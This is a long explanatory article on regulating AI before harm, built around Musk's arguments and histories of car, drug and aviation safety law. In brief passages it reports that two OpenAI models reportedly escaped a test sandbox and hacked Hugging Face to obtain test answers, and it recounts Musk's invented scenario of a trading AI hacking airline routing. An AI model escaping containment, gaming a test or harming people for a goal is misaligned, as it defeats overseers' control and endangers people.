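# Regulating AI After Harm Appears: Why Rules Lag Behind Technology and What Self-Improving Systems Change

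## The claim that AI rules cannot wait for harm

A government can regulate a new technology before it hurts anyone, by requiring tests, licences or reports, or it can wait for injuries and write rules in response. The car is the usual example of waiting, since people drove for decades before the law required seat belts. Many politicians and AI researchers now argue that governments cannot wait in the same way with artificial intelligence (AI), because the first really serious harm might be too large, or too hard to undo, for anyone to learn from it.

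The best-known version of this argument comes from Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX. In July 2017, he told US state governors at the National Governors Association's *NGA 2017 Summer Meeting* that AI was "a rare case where I think we need to be proactive in regulation", since by the time governments reacted it would be too late. According to The Singju Post's transcript, he said that governments normally set up a regulatory agency only after bad things happen, the public protests and many years pass, with companies resisting throughout. He thought this had been bad but survivable, because car accidents, plane crashes, faulty drugs and bad food harmed some people but not society as a whole, whereas AI put civilization at risk. Morris (2017), in *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the ‘Greatest Risk We Face’*, considered these strong words from a man whom some people associated with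 cyberlibertarianism, the view that the state should leave technology alone.

Musk also wanted government to act because only a regulator could slow every AI company at once. He argued that the companies are in a race, and that one that slows down alone will lose to its rivals and face complaints from its shareholders.

CBS News' *Elon Musk Talks Cars And Humanity's Fate With Governors* reports that two governors, John Hickenlooper of Colorado and Doug Ducey of Arizona, pressed Musk for specifics. Ducey, who had spent much of his time in office cutting regulations, asked how anyone could write rules before knowing what they were dealing with. He said that if people were told about an explosive gas they could not see, smell or taste, they would ban it, and nobody would have natural gas. Musk's proposal was milder than his warnings. He wanted an ordinary regulatory agency that would first find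 out what AI companies were doing, with safety rules to follow once it understood.

Musk returned to the subject on Joe Rogan's podcast in September 2018, using seat belts as his example. According to The Singju Post's transcript, he said the car industry had fought off a seat-belt requirement for more than a decade, even though it was clear from the numbers that belts saved lives. With AI, he said, "You can't take 10 years from the point at which it's dangerous." When Rogan suggested that AI would be able to improve itself, Musk agreed. By then he had become fatalistic. He had tried for years to persuade people to slow AI down and regulate it, but nobody had listened. The people he tried to persuade included President Obama and Congress, according to Indie Auto's *Elon Musk’s infamous interview*.

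The seat-belt example fits his argument slightly awkwardly. By his own account, the industry delayed the rules even though regulators had the evidence, so an agency that only gained more insight would not have saved those lives.

Musk's proposed solution has changed more since then than his view of the problem. His AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX, competes in the race he described. *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that in July 2026 he proposed that the leading companies hold a call about safety every few weeks and give one another a week or two of early access to new models. Musk doubted that officials without deep technical knowledge could judge whether a model was fit for release. Government would act only if a company left a serious concern unaddressed. He wanted the scheme to start immediately and called even six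 months a long delay. CNA's *Musk proposes peer review for frontier AI models in Economist interview* noted that he recorded the interview just before OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get the answers to a test.

In September Musk widened the proposal to include three or four Chinese companies. StartupCafe's *Elon Musk cere ca OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta şi marile companii chineze* reported that none of xAI's rivals had yet agreed to it. The same month, Knudsen's *Musk kritiserer Europas KI-reguleringer* (2026) reported his complaint that Europe's AI rules were badly slowing development. In an October interview, published in Chinese as Huxiu's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), he said that the threat to human survival remained and that no single person could stop the race.

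Review before release is a control that comes before harm, whoever carries it out, though it is fair to suspect Musk for wanting competitors rather than officials to check his products. The more serious problem is that his 2017 argument counts against his 2026 proposal. If no company can slow down alone without falling behind, a voluntary call every few weeks will not change that, and his proposal leaves until last the one body that could hold every company back.

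Several people and groups agree that someone should act before AI causes harm, though they disagree about who should act and how forcefully. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each published strikingly similar proposals for regulation within five weeks in June and July 2026. The think tank Third Way wants mandatory vetting of the most powerful models and no public release for any that fail. In November Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress from Arizona, went further and called for a pause on advanced AI development. Rediff's *Brave new world* covered her call and Musk's brief reply.

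### Terms

Regulation after harm, or *ex post* regulation, consists of rules, recalls or liability that begin after damage has occurred. For example, a company may have to recall a toaster after it causes several kitchen fires.

Regulation before harm, or *ex ante* regulation, imposes duties such as testing, licensing or reporting before any damage has occurred. The driving test is a familiar example, since new drivers must take it even if they have never crashed. Legislators may well have adopted it, however, because of crashes that earlier drivers had. The argument about AI concerns the harder case, in which the rule has to exist before the technology's first disaster.

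Regulatory lag is the time from the first serious harm, or from the first credible warning of it, to effective protection. If a town puts a traffic light at a junction two years after the first fatal crash and nine years after residents first complained, the lag is two years from the crash or nine from the complaint. Musk's ten years start at "the point at which it's dangerous", which is neither the first harm nor the first warning and is hard to date.

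This article divides the lag into five stages: detection, attribution, decision, compliance and turnover. For example, one make of electric heater might sometimes start fires. Detection ends when someone, perhaps a fire officer, notices too many fires. Attribution ends when a laboratory traces them to the heater's plug. Decision ends when the government adopts a binding rule about plugs. Compliance ends when the rule takes effect and every new heater has a safe plug. Turnover ends when the old heaters are gone from people's homes.

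Musk's list for Rogan covered most of this (damage, outcry, investigation, committee, rule-making, oversight) but left out turnover, which he had explained to the governors the year before when discussing electric cars. A car lasts 15 to 20 years, so a year's production replaces at most about a fifteenth of the cars on the road. He estimated that even after every new car is electric, it would take another five to ten years for most cars on the road to be electric. The same arithmetic applies to a safety device that the law requires only in new cars.

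Most current AI uses machine learning. Engineers write a procedure that adjusts a very large set of numbers inside the program until its outputs fit a body of examples, rather than writing its rules by hand. A spam filter learns this way from messages that users have marked as junk.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Most people use one as the newest model in a paid chatbot. A model leaves the frontier when better ones appear, so the term is awkward to use in a rule. Fortune (2026) reported that a voluntary US framework covers models that are closed-source (the developer keeps their inner workings private), have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks. A person familiar with the briefing told the magazine that nobody had clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk".

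Self-improvement means that AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better. Anita Chabria, in the Los Angeles Times' *Elon abandons Trump, but AI marches on* (2026), describes it as models making more powerful models with no human interference. Here the term also covers research that people direct, and it doesn't require any model to rewrite itself.

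### The argument in five premises

Musk never set the argument out step by step. A version that others could test would run like this:

1. Rules for new technologies have usually followed visible harm by years or decades.
2. Societies could bear this because the harms were limited, traceable and correctable.
3. Machine learning weakens those conditions.
4. Self-improvement could weaken them much further.
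5. The cost of acting early is smaller than the cost of acting late.

Therefore some controls must exist before the harm does.

Premises 1 and 2 are a concession to the obvious objection that societies have always waited for harm and managed well enough, along with an explanation of why waiting worked. Under premises 3 and 4, that explanation no longer applies. Premise 5 is a comparison of the danger with the burden of preventing it. Without premise 5, the argument doesn't establish what anyone should do, because preventing a new and severe danger can still be worse than suffering it.

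"Harm" in the conclusion has to mean severe harm that a society struggles to reverse, because smaller harms, such as the attack on Hugging Face, have already happened. "Some" is also a very weak word, so a duty to report to a government agency would satisfy the conclusion, as would Ansari's pause. A reader could therefore accept all five premises and still think most of the actual proposals foolish.

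### What would refute each premise

Premise 1 is about what usually happens, so one counterexample does not refute it. Musk himself gave the governors one when he said that in the early days of the car, many states required someone to walk a hundred paces ahead of it with a lantern, because a carriage that moved by itself frightened people. To refute the premise, a historian would need to show that, across a broad set of technologies, binding rules mostly came before the first serious injuries or within months of them. The historian would also have to choose the technologies without regard to when their rules came, because the disasters people remember are the ones no rule prevented.

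Premise 2 could be false because the harms of past technologies were not limited, traceable and correctable. If some past technology did worldwide or permanent damage, and societies waited to regulate it and still came through, then something else must have made the delay tolerable, and the contrast with AI is much weaker. The premise could also be false because societies did not tolerate the delay well. Musk told Rogan that a great many people died before regulators required seat belts. Anyone who finds those deaths intolerable should reject premise 2, but this doesn't help opponents of early AI rules, because it strengthens the case for early rules for every technology.

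Musk illustrated premise 3 with a story he told the governors, stressing that he had made it up. An AI system told to maximise the value of a share portfolio buys defence stocks, hacks an airline's routing server to send a passenger plane over a war zone, and tips off the people below that an enemy aircraft is overhead. Investigators would have the wreckage and the missile, but very little to lead them to the software. Premise 3 is false if the damage from machine-learning systems mostly stays local, if investigators can usually trace it to a particular model, and if developers can correct a faulty model at least as easily as a carmaker can recall a car. The last condition is plausible, because a company that runs a model on its own servers can change it for every user at once.

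Premise 4 is hard to refute because it uses the word "could", but that also makes it weak by itself. The Times Leader's *Apply time-tested wisdom to new challenges from AI* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as writing that self-improving systems "could outrun our ability to understand and control these systems". Nathan Calvin of the AI safety organization Encode went further, telling the Los Angeles Times that automation is already accelerating AI progress. An opponent would have to show a limit to this acceleration. AI research may depend on scarce chips and slow experiments, so that even very able automated researchers speed it up only a little. Alternatively, the same systems might help governments detect and trace harm as quickly as they help companies build new models, in which case the regulatory lag would shrink along with the time available to respond.

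Premise 5 compares the costs of acting early and waiting. Let C be the cost of an early rule, p the chance of severe harm if nobody acts early, and L the part of the resulting loss that an early rule would prevent but a late one would not. Acting early costs less when p × L is greater than C.

Critics have disputed both sides of that inequality. Musk himself told the governors that regulations are "immortal" unless someone repeals them, which raises C, because a mistaken rule keeps costing money long after everyone has seen the mistake. C is higher still if, as the *Las Vegas Review-Journal* editorial reprinted in the Times Leader argues, rules with the industry's approval would keep today's top companies in place almost permanently. The editorial's other complaint, that slowing American companies will not slow China, affects L, since a rule prevents little if the harm can come from somewhere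 it does not reach. Ducey's worry about the gas affects both C and L. It is a version of what scholars call the Collingridge dilemma, in which nobody knows a technology's effects while it is easy to change, and by the time they do, it is hard to change. A rule written in ignorance may forbid the wrong thing and allow the dangerous one.

L counts only the loss that a rule would actually prevent, so the scale of the danger is not enough to establish premise 5. If L is the end of civilization, p × L exceeds almost any cost even when p is tiny, but a useless rule prevents nothing, however terrible the danger. Opponents of the premise therefore don't need to show that AI is safe, and supporters have to defend each rule separately. A duty to report costs little and might easily pass this test where a pause would not.

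## Cars: from the first deaths to compulsory airbags

Britain regulated self-propelled vehicles two decades before Karl Benz patented his petrol car in 1886. The Locomotive Act of 1865 limited them to 4 miles per hour in the country and 2 in towns. Each needed a crew of three, one of whom had to walk at least 60 yards ahead carrying a red flag. Parliament had in mind the steam engines that hauled ploughs and wagons between farms. The flag was a fairly sensible precaution, because these engines could weigh 14 tons, take up nine feet of a narrow lane, and frighten horses.

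People now often cite the Act as a warning against regulating AI early. An opinion piece in DC Journal claims that Britain passed it out of fear of cars, but the Act predates their arrival. Human Progress' *Don't Slam the Brakes on Technological Progress* makes a better criticism, that the Act stunted any early car industry and had the backing of the railway and horse-carriage lobbies. When small petrol cars arrived from France and Germany in the 1890s, the courts treated them as locomotives. In 1895 magistrates at Farnham, in Surrey, fined the inventor John Henry Knight and his assistant for using a locomotive without a licence, although the vehicle was a two-seater that weighed less than a quarter of a ton.

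Parliament had already dropped the flag requirement in 1878, although somebody still had to walk 20 yards in front of the vehicle. Motor Sport's *Red Flag* explains that the London to Brighton run of November 1896 celebrated a new law, the Locomotives on Highways Act, and not the end of the flag rule, as is popularly believed. The Act freed vehicles under three tons from the walking attendant and let them travel at up to 14 miles per hour, but officials then set the limit at 12.

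The Locomotive Acts were a mistake for cars because Parliament wrote them for other vehicles. It kept the walking attendant and the 4-mile-per-hour limit for ten years after Benz's patent, and nobody can say how large a car industry Britain would otherwise have had in 1890. But once a fair number of people wanted to drive, Parliament changed the law within about a year, so this regulation, at least, was not permanent in the way Musk fears. The change would have come sooner if the government had not fallen in 1895 with a bill before the House.

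By then motor vehicles had begun to kill people. Mary Ward, an Irish naturalist, died in 1869 when she fell under the wheel of her cousins' steam carriage. A car giving demonstration rides in London killed Bridget Driscoll on 17 August 1896, three days after the new Act received royal assent. In New York an electric taxi killed Henry Bliss in 1899 as he stepped off a streetcar.

### Drivers and roads first

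Lawmakers responded to the danger by regulating drivers. The *1903 Motor Car Act* page in Grace's Guide summarises Britain's next law, which created an offence of reckless driving, made owners register their cars and display a number, and raised the speed limit to 20 miles per hour. Drivers needed a licence, but the council issued one to anybody who paid five shillings. Britain did not make new drivers pass a test until 1935, nearly forty years after Driscoll's death, and by then many thousands more people had died on its roads.

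American states followed a similar course. Connecticut set a statewide speed limit in 1901, Massachusetts and Missouri began licensing drivers in 1903, and Cleveland put up an electric traffic signal in 1914. Governments mostly left car design to the industry. According to *Motor Vehicle Safety* (Canis, 2021), the Society of Automotive Engineers, a professional body founded in 1905, was for decades the main source of vehicle safety standards, and states often adopted its recommendations for brakes, headlamps and windscreen wipers. National politicians saw little useful role for Congress beyond helping to build better roads.

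Road deaths were climbing again in 1946 after wartime petrol rationing ended, and in May President Truman called a national highway safety conference in Washington. The conference produced a programme of uniform traffic laws, stricter enforcement, driver education and better road engineering, but it included very little about what happened to people inside a car during a crash.

This approach was defensible. The US road death rate fell from about 24 per 100 million miles driven in 1921 to about 5 in 1961, even though the federal government barely regulated car design. Better roads, more experienced drivers and better medical care presumably all helped. But people were also driving far more, so the number of deaths kept growing, and after 1961 the rate rose to about 5.5.

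Hugh DeHaven, who had survived a plane crash as a trainee pilot in the First World War, studied people who lived through long falls and concluded that their survival depended heavily on what they landed on. From the 1940s, he and his colleagues at Cornell University applied this idea to crashes. Occupants usually died in a second collision, when they hit the steering column, the dashboard or the road outside a fraction of a second after the car hit something. Manufacturers could make that second collision less deadly even if drivers never improved.

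### The 1966 Act

Congress moved slowly at first, passing three small laws between 1962 and 1964 that set standards for brake fluid, seat belts and the cars the federal government bought. In November 1965 the lawyer Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which accused carmakers of putting style and profit ahead of safety. The National Safety Council estimated that crashes on American roads that year killed 49,000 people and caused $8.5 billion in damage, lost wages and medical costs, according to the Association of Centers for the Study of Congress.

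The carmakers blamed bad drivers and bad roads. General Motors also hired private detectives to look into Nader's life, and its president had to apologise at a televised Senate hearing in March 1966. President Johnson's bill would have let officials decide whether to set vehicle standards. Senator Abraham Ribicoff of Connecticut argued that the law should require them to, and Congress agreed. The Senate passed its version 76 to 0, the House passed its own 371 to 0, and Johnson signed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act on 9 September 1966. The Act required interim standards by the end of January 1967 and revised ones a year later, and made manufacturers notify buyers of safety defects.

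The law came 67 years after the death of Henry Bliss, about 20 years after DeHaven's research, and ten months after the publication of Nader's book. The last interval is probably the most telling, because it shows how fast a legislature can act once a harm it has known about for decades becomes a scandal.

Even under the Act, Canis explains, manufacturers test their own cars and certify that they comply, whereas a new drug needs approval before it can be sold. Once a model is on sale, the agency that Congress created, now the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), buys a sample from dealers and checks it. If a car fails, NHTSA can order a recall.

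### Twenty-nine years to an airbag

The new standards put seat belts in every new car, but hardly anybody wore them. Belt use was still under 15% in 1983, according to *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS for Passenger Cars* by Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024). (FMVSS are the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, NHTSA's rules for new vehicles.) Regulators liked airbags because they work without the occupant having to do anything. An American engineer, John Hetrick, had patented one in 1953.

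Two of the five stages of regulatory lag were over before the airbag story properly began. Officials had detected the deaths, since they counted them every year, and DeHaven and others had established what caused many of them. Regulators still had to adopt a rule, manufacturers had to comply, and old cars had to leave the road.

On 2 July 1969 the agency gave notice that it intended to require automatic protection in frontal crashes. It spent two years answering objections and issued a final rule in July 1971.

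The car industry, the White House, the courts and the public delayed the airbag rule for the next five and a half years. In April 1971 Ford's chairman and its president met privately with President Nixon, whose staff then pressed the agency to postpone airbags and accept an ignition interlock instead, which kept the engine from starting until the people in front had buckled up. Chrysler sued, and in 1972 a federal appeals court accepted that the agency could require technology not yet in general use, but suspended the rule because its specification of the crash-test dummy was too vague for a fair test. Interlocks reached showrooms in 1973, and drivers hated them so much that Congress banned the agency from requiring them the following year. In December 1976 William Coleman, President Gerald Ford's transportation secretary, found that airbags were feasible and affordable but declined to require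 them because he expected the public to rebel again. He asked the companies to sell a trial fleet instead.

Another seven and a half years passed while administrations reversed each other. Brock Adams, Coleman's successor under President Carter, ordered automatic protection in all new cars by the 1984 model year. Manufacturers could use either airbags or automatic belts, which wrap around the occupant as the door closes. President Reagan took office in January 1981, with the car industry in a slump, and by October NHTSA had rescinded the order. Manufacturers planned to comply almost entirely by using automatic belts that people could detach, and NHTSA justified its decision by saying it could no longer be confident that these belts would save many lives.

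Insurance companies, which pay for crashes, sued the agency. In June 1983, the Supreme Court held in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* that the withdrawal of the rule was "arbitrary and capricious", meaning that the agency had not given adequate reasons for it. NHTSA had rejected detachable belts as ineffective without considering the obvious alternative of requiring airbags. All nine justices agreed on this, but only five thought the agency had also dismissed the belts too quickly. An agency must therefore explain why it is withdrawing a rule, much as it must when it makes one. Rather than order airbags itself, the Court sent the matter back to the Department of Transportation, where Elizabeth Dole issued a new rule in July 1984.

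Dole's rule phased in automatic protection from the 1987 model year, but the requirement would lapse if states with two-thirds of the population passed suitable laws making people wear seat belts. Not enough states did. Manufacturers could still choose automatic belts, and many did, so it took another seven and a half years, and a change in the market, to settle on airbags. Chrysler made driver airbags standard and advertised them, buyers turned out to want them, and the industry's opposition faded. In December 1991 Congress made airbags compulsory by statute, giving manufacturers until 1 September 1998, more than six and a half years, to install them in all new cars and light trucks.

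The decision therefore took about 22 years, and compliance nearly seven more. Replacing the older cars added further time. Canis gives the average age of American cars and light trucks as 8.9 years in 2000 and 11.8 in 2019. If a car lasts 15 to 20 years, the figure Musk gives, the last vehicles built without airbags would have left the road between about 2013 and 2018. Close to half a century passed between the first notice and a fleet in which nearly everyone had an airbag.

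Any estimate of the lives lost to the delay depends heavily on whose figure for airbags one uses. In 1977 NHTSA expected automatic protection to prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. Canis reports a later NHTSA estimate that frontal airbags saved 42,856 lives up to 2012, which is less than four years' worth of the forecast. Part of the gap is due to old cars, but a larger part is probably due to seat belts, since an airbag adds much less for somebody who is already wearing one. Belts saved 329,715 lives over the same period, nearly eight times as many. They had been in cars since the late 1960s, and more than half of all front-seat occupants eventually wore them, persuaded by state laws that the way out Dole offered had encouraged. People certainly died because of the delay, but the agency fought for decades over the less valuable device and, even with the evidence available, misjudged how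 much that device would do.

### How many lives the standards saved

NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* credits the agency's standards with preventing more than 860,000 deaths from 1968 to 2019. In the research behind that announcement, which NHTSA published in December 2024, Simons and colleagues estimate that all the safety technologies together saved over 860,000 lives, but attribute only 64% of them, or 552,174, to the standards. They attribute the rest to technologies that manufacturers adopted voluntarily.

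NHTSA has collected data on fatal crashes since 1975, as The Regulatory Review's *Safety Standards Make an Impact* (2015) notes. Its statisticians use crash records to estimate how much each device reduces the risk of death, and can then estimate how many lives it saved from the number of people who died despite having it. If a device cuts the risk by a fraction e, and d people die despite having it, then it saved roughly d × e / (1 − e) others. For example, if a device prevents 45% of deaths and 1,100 of its users die, it saved about 900 others. It is a good sign that the method can give unwelcome results, such as NHTSA's earlier finding that antilock brakes prevented crashes and injuries but not deaths.

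Simons and colleagues count only improvements over the equipment that came with every 1965 model. To separate the effect of the standards from voluntary action, they look at how many new cars already had a device shortly before NHTSA proposed to require it. If 30% had it then and all new cars have it two years later, they attribute 30% to voluntary action and 70% to the standard, for every later year. This favors NHTSA because it assumes that the device would not have spread any further without the standard, even if customers were asking for it. A smaller bias works against NHTSA, since some early voluntary equipment may not have met the eventual standard.

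Even with a large discount to the benefits, the standards appear well worth their cost. Simons and colleagues estimate that all the technologies cost about $1 trillion in 2019 dollars over the 52 years, including the extra fuel that heavier cars burn. They put the benefits at $17.3 trillion if lost quality of life is included, or $3.7 trillion counting only economic losses such as medical bills and lost wages. The average 2019 car carried $2,428 worth of this equipment.

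Belts and airbags protect people once a crash has begun, and an estimate like this assumes that they don't change the number of crashes. Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, thought this assumption was wrong. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975) he argued that a safer car makes risky driving less dangerous for the driver, so people do more of it. If a device halves a driver's chance of dying in a crash and he responds by having twice as many crashes, he is no safer than before, and the pedestrians around him are in more danger. Peltzman fitted a statistical model to the years before the 1966 Act, with variables such as income, drinking, speed and the share of young drivers, and projected it forward. By 1972 fewer people were dying inside cars but more were dying outside them, and the total was about what the model predicted without any regulation.

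Peltzman's critics attacked both his data and his model. The injury researcher Leon Robertson, among others, objected that his count of people outside cars included motorcyclists, whose numbers were growing for reasons unrelated to seat belts. John Graham and Steven Garber showed in 1984 that the result depended on the model's mathematical form, and that some equally reasonable versions implied that the standards had saved thousands of lives. In the same year, Graham and Robert Crandall found signs that drivers offset some of the safety gain, though much less than all of it. It is also hard to see how drivers could respond to a collapsible steering column, which they will not notice until they hit it. Peltzman probably identified a real effect but greatly overestimated its size.

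One cannot credit NHTSA's standards with the whole fall in deaths per mile since 1966, because the rate fell about as fast before the Act. It dropped from about 24 deaths per 100 million miles in 1921 to 5.5 in 1966, and then to about 1.1 in 2019, an average fall of roughly 3% a year in both periods. The standards may still have helped. The rate had stopped falling by the 1960s, perhaps because the easiest improvements in roads and driving had run out, so the earlier trend might not have resumed without the standards.

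The lawyers Mashaw and Harfst write in *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference*, their 2017 history of NHTSA, that the agency's own research suggests much of the reduction would have happened anyway, because of factors other than safety technology. NHTSA's figures support this. Kahane's *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (2015), the forerunner of the 2024 estimate, found by Canis's account that vehicle technologies had made the risk of death 56% lower in 2012 than in 1960. Canis puts the total fall in the death rate over about six decades at 80%. If technology alone reduces a risk of 100 to 44, other factors must reduce it from 44 to 20, which is about as large a proportional cut. Technology would then account for roughly half of the fall, and the standards for roughly a third if they were responsible for about 64% of what technology achieved. This is only a rough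 calculation because the periods do not match exactly, but even a third of the fall represents a great many lives saved.

### Why recalls survived in court

Congress expected NHTSA to force manufacturers to invent and install safety technology they didn't want, and until about 1974 the agency tried to do so. By the mid-1980s it had largely stopped writing such rules and was recalling defective cars instead. Mashaw and Harfst blame this mainly on what they call the legal culture, the combined signals from judges, Congress and presidents about what an agency may legitimately do.

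A manufacturer could challenge a new standard in court before it applied to any car. NHTSA then had only forecasts of how well the device would work, what it would cost and whether drivers would tolerate it, and a company's lawyers could find fault with any of them. The Chrysler case, with its dispute over the crash-test dummy, was typical. Nobody disputed that frontal crashes killed people, but the agency could not yet specify a fair test of the device.

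A recall was far easier to defend, because the defective part had usually broken already. In a 1975 case about wheels on General Motors trucks, a federal appeals court accepted that a significant number of failures was enough to show a defect. Recalls also fit the idea, much older than regulation, that a seller who supplies faulty goods must put them right. Mashaw and Harfst describe American law as sceptical of coercive rules set in advance but accepting of penalties and compensation once someone's conduct has fallen short.

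They also find that recalls have no demonstrable effect on road safety overall. If they are right, the courts pushed the agency towards the less effective tool. NHTSA returned to writing standards around the turn of the century, mostly under orders from Congress, but it now tended to require equipment that manufacturers were already fitting, which made the rules easy to defend. For example, one make offered electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, as standard in 1998. By 2007, Simons and colleagues find it in 20% of new cars and 49% of new light trucks and vans. Companies therefore had little reason to sue when NHTSA required it in all of these vehicles from the 2012 model year.

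Other scholars doubt parts of this story. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told a Senate hearing in 2013 that the data did not support the supposed slowdown in rules and surge in recalls. *State Farm* also complicates the story, because in that case the Supreme Court overturned the agency's decision to abandon a standard. But the courts had already helped delay the airbag by years, and the ruling only sent the rule back to the agency for reconsideration.

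### What made the delay survivable

Societies got through all this partly because each car crash killed a few people at most, and everyone else could still argue about what to do. The total was terrible, nearly 50,000 Americans in a single year, but the deaths were spread across many separate crashes. They were also hard to overlook. Police, coroners and insurers had recorded them long before NHTSA built a national database, so nobody in 1966 had to argue about whether people were dying.

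Investigators could also isolate causes by examining a wreck to see what had struck the driver, or by comparing thousands of crashes in cars with and without a given device. This mattered again after airbags became common. The rule requiring them had taken nearly thirty years and still contained a lethal mistake. Early airbags inflated so forcefully that they killed more than 200 people, many of them children, often in minor crashes. Investigators traced those deaths to the airbags, NHTSA let manufacturers fit less powerful ones from 1997, and better designs followed.

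Recalls did not fix every defective car. Canis reports that owners and dealers completed only 67% of recall repairs between 2010 and 2014. By January 2021, more than five years after the recall of over 63 million Takata airbags, nearly 16 million potentially defective ones had still not been replaced. But an unrepaired car mainly endangers the people in and near it, and it eventually wears out.

It also helped that cars changed slowly, although slow turnover lengthened the lag. Researchers' findings about one generation of cars still applied to the next. A driver in 1998 sat behind a steering wheel, facing a windscreen, at much the same speeds as a driver in 1969, and in a fatal crash was likely to die in the same ways. The airbag rule therefore still fitted the problem, even though it arrived 29 years late.

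## Other technologies: rules after harm and rules before it

Cars might be a misleading example. They killed people one or two at a time, drivers took much of the blame, and the public loved them. If governments regulated most other technologies sooner, or before anyone was hurt, then premise 1, that rules usually follow visible harm by years or decades, would rest on one unrepresentative case.

The table gives dates for nine other cases. The dates are debatable, especially for the first large harm, which was a single disaster in some cases and a slow accumulation of illness in others. The first binding rule was sometimes too weak to protect many people.

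| Case | First credible warning | First large harm | First binding rule | Years from warning to rule | Years from harm to rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat boilers, US | 1824: explosion of the *Aetna* prompts a bill in Congress | 1830: *Helen McGregor*, about 60 dead | 1838 (a stronger Act in 1852) | 14 | 8 |
| Untested medicines, US | 1933: regulators ask for a new law | 1937: Elixir Sulfanilamide, over 100 dead | 1938 | 5 | Under 1 |
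| Thalidomide | 1960: reports of nerve damage | 1961: doctors link birth defects to the drug | 1962 (US) | 2 | 1 |
| Midair collisions, US | 1948: report on controlling growing traffic | 1956: Grand Canyon, 128 dead | 1958 | 10 | 2 |
| Asbestos, UK | 1898: factory inspector's report | 1906: report of about 50 deaths in France | 1931 (ban in 1999) | 33 | 25 |
| Leaded petrol, US | 1922: chemist's letter | 1924: deaths of factory workers | 1973 | 51 | 49 |
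| Ozone-destroying gases | 1974: scientific paper | 1985: report of the Antarctic ozone hole | 1987 (international) | 13 | 2 |
| Recombinant DNA, US | 1973: concern at a scientific meeting | None known | 1976 | 3 | None |
| Civil nuclear power, US | 1947: first reactor safety committee | 1986: Chernobyl, in the Soviet Union | 1954 | 7 | Rule came 32 years earlier |

### A drug law in under nine months

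In the 1930s, sulfanilamide was a new and very effective treatment for streptococcal infections, taken as a tablet or powder. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) reports that in June 1937 a salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee said customers in the southern states wanted a liquid version. The company's chief chemist, Harold Watkins, found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol. The firm checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and smell but not for toxicity, and began shipping it in early September. Diethylene glycol destroys the kidneys. Medical journals had already reported its toxicity, and a few animal tests would have confirmed it.

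It took about five weeks to detect the harm and identify its cause. On 11 October doctors in Tulsa told the American Medical Association that an unfamiliar sulfanilamide mixture was killing patients. The association's laboratory identified the solvent and put out a warning by newspaper and radio. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) heard on 14 October and assigned nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to find the bottles. Inspectors and local officials recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. Those six gallons killed 107 people by the FDA's count. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act*, a later medical history, puts the number at 105.

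The FDA had no legal power to seize a medicine merely because it was poisonous. It seized Massengill's elixir for misbranding, because an elixir contains alcohol and this product did not. Ballentine notes that the agency could have done nothing if the firm had called it a solution.

President Roosevelt signed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on 25 June 1938, eight and a half months after the reports from Tulsa. The act required manufacturers to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. Congress acted quickly because it already had a bill, which had been stalled since 1933. Other medicines had killed people more gradually during those years, but Congress had not passed the bill in response. Walter Campbell, who ran the FDA, listed several of these medicines, including dinitrophenol, which also blinded some users, and cinchophen, a rheumatism remedy that damaged the liver. The elixir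 killed its victims, many of them children, within weeks, and everyone could see which product and company were responsible.

The 1938 Act, passed after one disaster, was already in force when thalidomide caused another. The German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling the drug in 1957 as a sedative, and many women took it for morning sickness. By the time the company withdrew it in West Germany, in November 1961, it had caused severe malformations in about 10,000 babies worldwide. The application to sell it in the United States had reached Frances Kelsey at the FDA in September 1960. She thought the safety data were thin and worried about reports of nerve damage in adults, so she kept asking the applicant for more data until news of the birth defects, which she had not been looking for, came from Germany. The United States had about 17 such births, mostly to women who had taken samples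 from a supposed trial or pills from abroad.

Ballentine credits the 1938 Act with this escape and observes that Congress then once again passed a pending bill, the Drug Amendments of 1962. The amendments tightened control of drug trials, which was relevant to the thalidomide case. But their main new requirement, proof that a drug works, had little to do with the disaster that got them passed, because thalidomide was an effective sedative.

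### Collisions and explosions

Two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon on 30 June 1956, killing all 128 people aboard. Congress then set up the agency that is now the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), whose *Lockheed L-1049 Super Constellation and Douglas DC-7* explains how the rules allowed the crash. The crew of the TWA flight asked to climb to 21,000 feet, and a controller refused because a United flight was there. They then asked to fly 1,000 feet above the clouds. The controller agreed, which put them at 21,000 feet anyway and made the two crews responsible for seeing each other. About 18 minutes before the crash, a controller in Salt Lake City had reports showing both aircraft at the same height and due to cross the same line at the same minute. He did not warn the crews, and the rules did not require him to.

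This did not surprise people in aviation. A committee had recommended better navigation equipment and traffic control in 1948, but budget cuts slowed the work. Aircraft collided in midair over the United States 80 times between 1950 and 1955, though none of those accidents involved two large airliners. President Eisenhower had appointed Edward Curtis to advise on the problem in February 1956, and in May 1957 Curtis proposed an independent aviation agency. *Air Law*, a law review note on the eventual Act, reports that Congress saw no urgency until several more tragedies had occurred. According to the FAA's *Recognizing 67 Years of Advancing Aviation Safety*, Eisenhower asked Congress on 13 June 1958 to pass a law, after two collisions between military and civil aircraft that spring. He signed it ten weeks later.

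Aviation supports premise 1 less well than it first appears. According to the FAA's official history, the 1958 Act replaced three earlier acts, the oldest from 1926, when airlines carried very few passengers. The government already licensed pilots and aircraft. The collision exposed a gap in the rules for a technology that Congress had regulated fairly early.

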